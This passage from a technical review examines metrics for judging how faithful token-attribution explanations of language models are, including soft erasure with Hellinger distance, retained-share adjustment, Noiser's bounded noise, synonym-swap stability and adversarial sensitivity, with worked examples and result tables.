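All these experiments used classifiers. A generative language model does not choose from a small set of classes, so an evaluator needs another way to measure how much its output has changed.

One option is to treat every token in the vocabulary as a class and check whether the most likely next token stays the same. This works well for prompts with one short answer, such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", or prompts that ask the model to classify a review and answer only "Positive" or "Negative". For open-ended text, though, even a switch to a synonym would count as a complete change.

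The soft metrics for generative models instead compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, a January 2026 paper by Xin Huang and Antoni Chan, credits this version to 2024 work by Zhao and Boxuan Shan. It uses the Hellinger distance:

H(P, P′) = (1/√2) · √( Σᵥ (√pᵥ − √p′ᵥ)² )

Here pᵥ and p′ᵥ are the probabilities of token v before and after the change to the input. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no possible token. In both soft metrics, this distance replaces the fall in the predicted class's probability. The denominator is now the distance between the outputs for the original input and an all-zero input.

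This removes the need for a sudden flip, but it ignores meaning. Suppose a model gives "big" a probability of 0.6 and "large" and "small" 0.2 each. The Hellinger distance is 0.33 whether "big" exchanges probabilities with "large" or with "small", although the exchange with "small" gives the sentence the opposite meaning.

Evaluating a longer answer requires scoring more than one token. Huang and Chan evaluate every fifth generated token and average the results. *Noiser*, an April 2025 paper by Mohammad Reza Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, generates ten tokens and averages over all of them. Either average can obscure the result for the one token that matters, such as a date or a name, when the model could predict many of the others from grammar alone.

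The same distance could extend the perturbation test to generative models. The evaluator would look for the smallest change to the embeddings in S that moves the output distribution by at least a chosen threshold. The result would depend on that threshold, which is unnecessary when the test looks for a change in the predicted class.

### Fixing how much of the input survives

A more basic flaw is that the soft erasure formulas give a perfect result on both metrics to an explanation that scores every token 1, and so doesn't distinguish between tokens. With these scores, soft removal blanks the whole input, so Soft-NC is 1, and soft keeping leaves the input unchanged, so Soft-NS is also 1.

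One of Zhao and Aletras's examples may show a milder form of this. Integrated gradients gave nearly equal scores to all the tokens in a news article about softball at the Athens Olympics. Under deletion, this explanation was about as good as a random one, with a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.186 against 0.194. Under soft erasure, it scored 0.997 on Soft-NC and 0.962 on Soft-NS, against 0.003 and 0.315 for the random one. Zhao and Aletras count this as a success for the soft metrics, but any explanation whose scores were all close to 1 would do as well.

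Huang and Chan measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder-only model, using IMDb film reviews. The importance scores determine how many words remain after soft keeping, and this number differed greatly between attribution methods.

| Attribution method | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
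| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores came second on Soft-NS, ahead of six real methods, apparently because they kept the most words. The rank correlation between the number of words kept and Soft-NS, calculated here from these figures, is 0.83. (Saliency is a plain gradient method. Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation inside the model. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.)

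Their solution is to adjust each method's scores so that all methods keep the same expected share of the input, π. The evaluator raises every score to a power α and chooses α so that the average comes out at π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where sᵢ is the score of token i and m is the number of tokens. The power never changes the order of the scores.

For example, suppose one method gives five tokens the scores 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.40. A second method gives them 0.32, 0.71, 0.95, 0.63 and 0.32, which average 0.59. The first method would keep 2.0 tokens on average and the second 2.9. Setting π to 0.40 gives α = 1 for the first method and α = 2 for the second. Squaring the second method's scores gives the first method's scores, apart from rounding, so the two now get the same result.

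Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of π, from 0.05 to 0.95, and report the area under each curve as π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS. They average over 15 random masks at each value, so the two metrics together need 2 × 19 × 15 = 570 runs of the model for each output token. Ordinary comprehensiveness needs far fewer runs, but none of the 570 requires a gradient.

The adjustment can't always reach its target. A score of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the power, so a method that gives half the tokens a score of zero can never keep more than half of the input on average.

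The published formula also departs from the original idea of soft erasure. It multiplies each token's whole embedding by a single random 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on the scores, so each token is either kept intact or deleted. This brings back the gaps that soft erasure was meant to avoid. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

### Results on decoder-only models

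Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. They repeated most of the comparison on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On π-Soft-NS, random scores had the lowest average on all three models, as they should. No real method was clearly the best.

π-Soft-NC is less convincing. On each of the three models, random scores had a better average than at least two real methods. On the 70B model, they averaged 0.377, compared with 0.370 for DeepLIFT and 0.366 for integrated gradients. Huang and Chan also note that most methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5. They can't tell whether this is because the model needs a lot of context or because the methods put the most important tokens in the wrong order.

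Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on all three models. One reason for caution is that Huang and Chan tried several values for the number of model layers Grad-ELLM combines and kept the best one for each dataset and model. They chose it using the same metrics as in the final comparison.

The second is that BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, has a large influence on the average. On one of the two smaller models, π-Soft-NC on BoolQ ranged from 1.557 to 2.398, and random scores reached 1.888. A value above 1 means that blanking part of the input changed the output more than blanking all of it, which suggests that the all-zero input is a poor reference point here. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls from first place to fourth on that model, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT.

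Huang and Chan also ran a version that keeps the model's attention fixed. When a token disappears, a language model may redistribute its attention among the remaining tokens. They stored the attention pattern from the original input and reused it for the altered inputs, so changes in the output came mainly from the missing content. Under this condition, gradient times input, saliency and DeepLIFT did well on π-Soft-NS, and Grad-ELLM lost its lead on π-Soft-NC for one of the two models. This version measures the model's behaviour with its original attention pattern, while the ordinary version also includes how the model adapts to the missing content.

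### Bounded noise

*Noiser* adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and looks for an amount that the prediction can survive. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Record the most likely next token and its probability.
2. Draw a noise vector n with one normally distributed number for each number in an embedding.
3. For each input token i, add k·n to its embedding and use a binary search to find the largest k that leaves the most likely next token unchanged. Call this value kᵢ.
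4. Take the smallest of these values, k_min.
5. Add k_min·n to each token in turn. The token's importance score is the resulting fall in the probability of the original next token.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use ten noise vectors for each prompt to make the scores more consistent. Suppose that, for the basketball prompt, the prediction stays the same with noise of up to k = 0.15 on "James", 0.40 on "plays" and 0.60 on "the". Then k_min is 0.15. If noise of that size on these words lowers the probability of "basketball" by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01 respectively, those drops are the importance scores.

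k_min is used because it should be small enough that adding the noise to any one token doesn't change the prediction. This assumes that if a certain amount of noise leaves the prediction unchanged, any smaller amount will too, which a binary search can't guarantee. An unchanged prediction also doesn't prove that the noisy embedding resembles those the model was trained on.

Noiser and the perturbation test both search for the point at which a prediction changes. But Noiser is an attribution method, because it produces token scores rather than evaluating existing ones. The value kᵢ also differs from ε(S) for a single token, because the noise points in a random direction, while the perturbation test searches for the worst one. An evaluator could build a test from Noiser's components by adding noise to all the tokens in S at once and measuring how much noise it takes to change the prediction.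 That test would measure average robustness to noise, without the difficulty of finding an optimal attack.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared Noiser with nine other attribution methods on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured faithfulness with Soft-NC and Soft-NS. For each metric, they divided a method's score by the score of a random explanation and took the logarithm, then added the two logarithms, so a total of zero means the method did no better than random.

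| Dataset | Noiser | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Known (short factual prompts) | 1.81 | 0.59 (gradient times input) |
| LongRA (related words separated by a distraction) | 5.07 | 3.01 (occlusion) |
| WikiBio (open-ended biographies) | 5.58 | 3.67 (occlusion) |

Noiser had the best score in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. On the factual prompts, however, nearly all of its lead came from Soft-NC, where it averaged 1.50 and the next best method averaged 0.70. On Soft-NS, it averaged 0.31 against 0.27 for occlusion, and it did slightly worse than random scores on two of the six models. Huang and Chan showed that methods also score better on Soft-NC if they give high scores to many tokens, but their comparison did not include Noiser. Some of Noiser's lead might disappear if all methods had to blank the same amount.

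The search for k_min may matter less than the name "bounded noise" suggests. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also tested a simpler version that skipped the search and scaled all noise to a length of about 1. It averaged 1.72 on the factual prompts, close to Noiser's 1.81, and did better than Noiser on both Gemma models.

They also gave a separate language model the half of each prompt's words that each method ranked highest and asked it to guess the completion. It guessed correctly 51% of the time with occlusion's words, 45% with Noiser's and 39% with LIME's. They present this as a measure of plausibility. It can't measure faithfulness, because the second model may find different words useful than the first model did.

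### Stability under synonym swaps

Blanking and noise both produce embeddings that match no word. Word substitution avoids this by changing the text itself. The tests below also focus on the explanation rather than the model, measuring how much a token ranking changes when the wording does.

Yin and colleagues proposed one such test, "stability", alongside the perturbation test. They assume that if two sentences mean nearly the same thing and the model gives them nearly the same score, a faithful attribution method should rank their tokens in nearly the same order.

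The test searches for the pair of sentences on which the attribution method performs worst. It goes through the tokens from most to least important, tries synonyms for each, and keeps the one that changes the token ranking most. It stops when the model's score has moved by more than a set amount or the number of swaps reaches a limit. The result is the rank correlation between the original and new token orders, and higher is better. Because the search needs only the final attribution scores, it works for any attribution method.

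For BERT on film reviews, vanilla PGD scored 0.853, gradient norm 0.850, integrated gradients 0.729 and LIME 0.458. Random scores got −0.343. Two unrelated rankings have an average correlation of about zero, but this result is negative because the search selects the worst case it can find.

LIME did much worse on the longer Yelp reviews, with a correlation of 0.002. This may be mostly due to its own randomness. LIME estimates its scores from a random sample of altered sentences, so two runs on the same sentence can return different scores, and the scores vary more when there are more tokens. An evaluator could check this by running LIME twice on the unchanged review. If the correlation between the two runs is already low, the synonyms aren't the cause.

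The more fundamental problem is that a low score can have two causes. The attribution method may be unreliable, or the model may have reached the same answer for the new sentence using different evidence. Ju and colleagues' experiment with the two-stage film review model showed that the second can happen. Yin and colleagues accept that telling the two apart requires further analysis.

A high score also doesn't prove that a method is faithful. A method that ranked tokens from left to right, without using the model, would score 1 on every sentence, because swapping a word for a synonym doesn't change its position.

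### Adversarial sensitivity

Manna and Sett instead look for small changes to the text that change the predicted class, and expect a faithful explanation to change as well. Their "adversarial sensitivity" measures how much the explanation changes, whereas the perturbation test that Yin and colleagues call "sensitivity" measures how easily the prediction changes.

They use three kinds of attack. The word-level attack tries up to 50 similar words for each word it targets. The character-level attack introduces small spelling changes. The third attack changes details that shouldn't matter, such as names, places and numbers. They accept an altered sentence only if the model gives the new class a probability of at least 70%. They then compare the two explanations with

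d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

where τ is a rank correlation that can handle lists of different lengths, since a misspelled word may split into more tokens. The distance d is 0 if the order stays the same, 0.5 if the two orders are unrelated and 1 if the order is exactly reversed. Higher is better.

The word-level attack reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.43% to 10.77%, so it produced plenty of pairs to compare. The third attack rarely succeeded, which makes its results less reliable. The table below shows the word-level results next to Yin and colleagues' stability scores for the same kind of model and dataset.

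| Attribution method | Stability | Adversarial sensitivity | Rank correlation implied by adversarial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.850 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.729 | 0.76 | −0.52 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.74 | −0.48 |
| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 0.66 | −0.32 |

(The row for integrated gradients uses the version that Manna and Sett label "Integrated Gradient × Input", which corresponds to the usual definition.)

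Gradient norm is the most stable of these methods and by far the least adversarially sensitive. Stability requires a ranking to stay the same when the model's output does, while adversarial sensitivity requires it to change when the output changes. Gradient norm's ranking changes little in either case. The left-to-right ranking is an extreme case, with perfect stability and zero adversarial sensitivity under word swaps. High adversarial sensitivity doesn't prove faithfulness either, since random scores would get about 0.5, well above gradient norm's 0.17.

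### Signed scores reverse when the class changes

LIME's implied correlation of −0.48 needs another explanation, because the ranking partly reversed. The likely reason is that LIME's scores are signed and refer to whichever class the model predicts. With two classes, a word that raises the probability of "positive" lowers the probability of "negative" by the same amount. When the prediction flips, every score changes sign, even if the model treats most of the words exactly as before.

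Suppose a linear classifier is applied to the sentence "A funny, slow movie." and only three words affect the logit, which is 3.0 + 0.5 − 2.5 = 1.0. Replacing "funny" with "comical" reduces that word's contribution from 3.0 to 1.0, so the logit falls to −1.0 and the prediction changes to negative, which now has a probability of 0.73.

| Word | Contribution to "positive", before | Contribution to "negative", after | Gradient norm, before and after |
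|---|---|---|---|
| funny / comical | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| movie | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| slow | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The ranking by contribution was "funny", "movie", "slow" and is now "slow", "movie", "comical". This is an exact reversal, so adversarial sensitivity is 1. Gradient norm ignores signs and gives the same ranking for both sentences, so its adversarial sensitivity is 0. The model treats "movie" and "slow" the same way in both sentences. Its output changed because "comical" contributes less than "funny", which took the total across zero. This case counts against Manna and Sett's argument that the model's reasoning must differ if its outputs do.

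Their results on news articles are consistent with this account. That task has four classes, so a word that counts against the old class doesn't necessarily count in favour of the new one, and signed scores should reverse less completely. For BERT under the word-level attack, adversarial sensitivity was 0.64 for LIME and 0.56 for integrated gradients, both closer to 0.5 than on film reviews. Gradient norm, which has no signs to reverse, rose slightly to 0.23. (Manna and Sett list this method only as "Gradient", and this explanation assumes that their version also ignores signs.)

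The evaluator can easily remove the effect of the signs by explaining the same class, such as "positive", before and after the attack. In the example, the contributions after the swap are then 1.0, 0.5 and −2.5, so the order stays the same and adversarial sensitivity is 0 for both methods. Any remaining change in the ranking would have to come from how the model treats the words or from noise in the attribution method. Running the method twice on the same sentence would show how much is noise.
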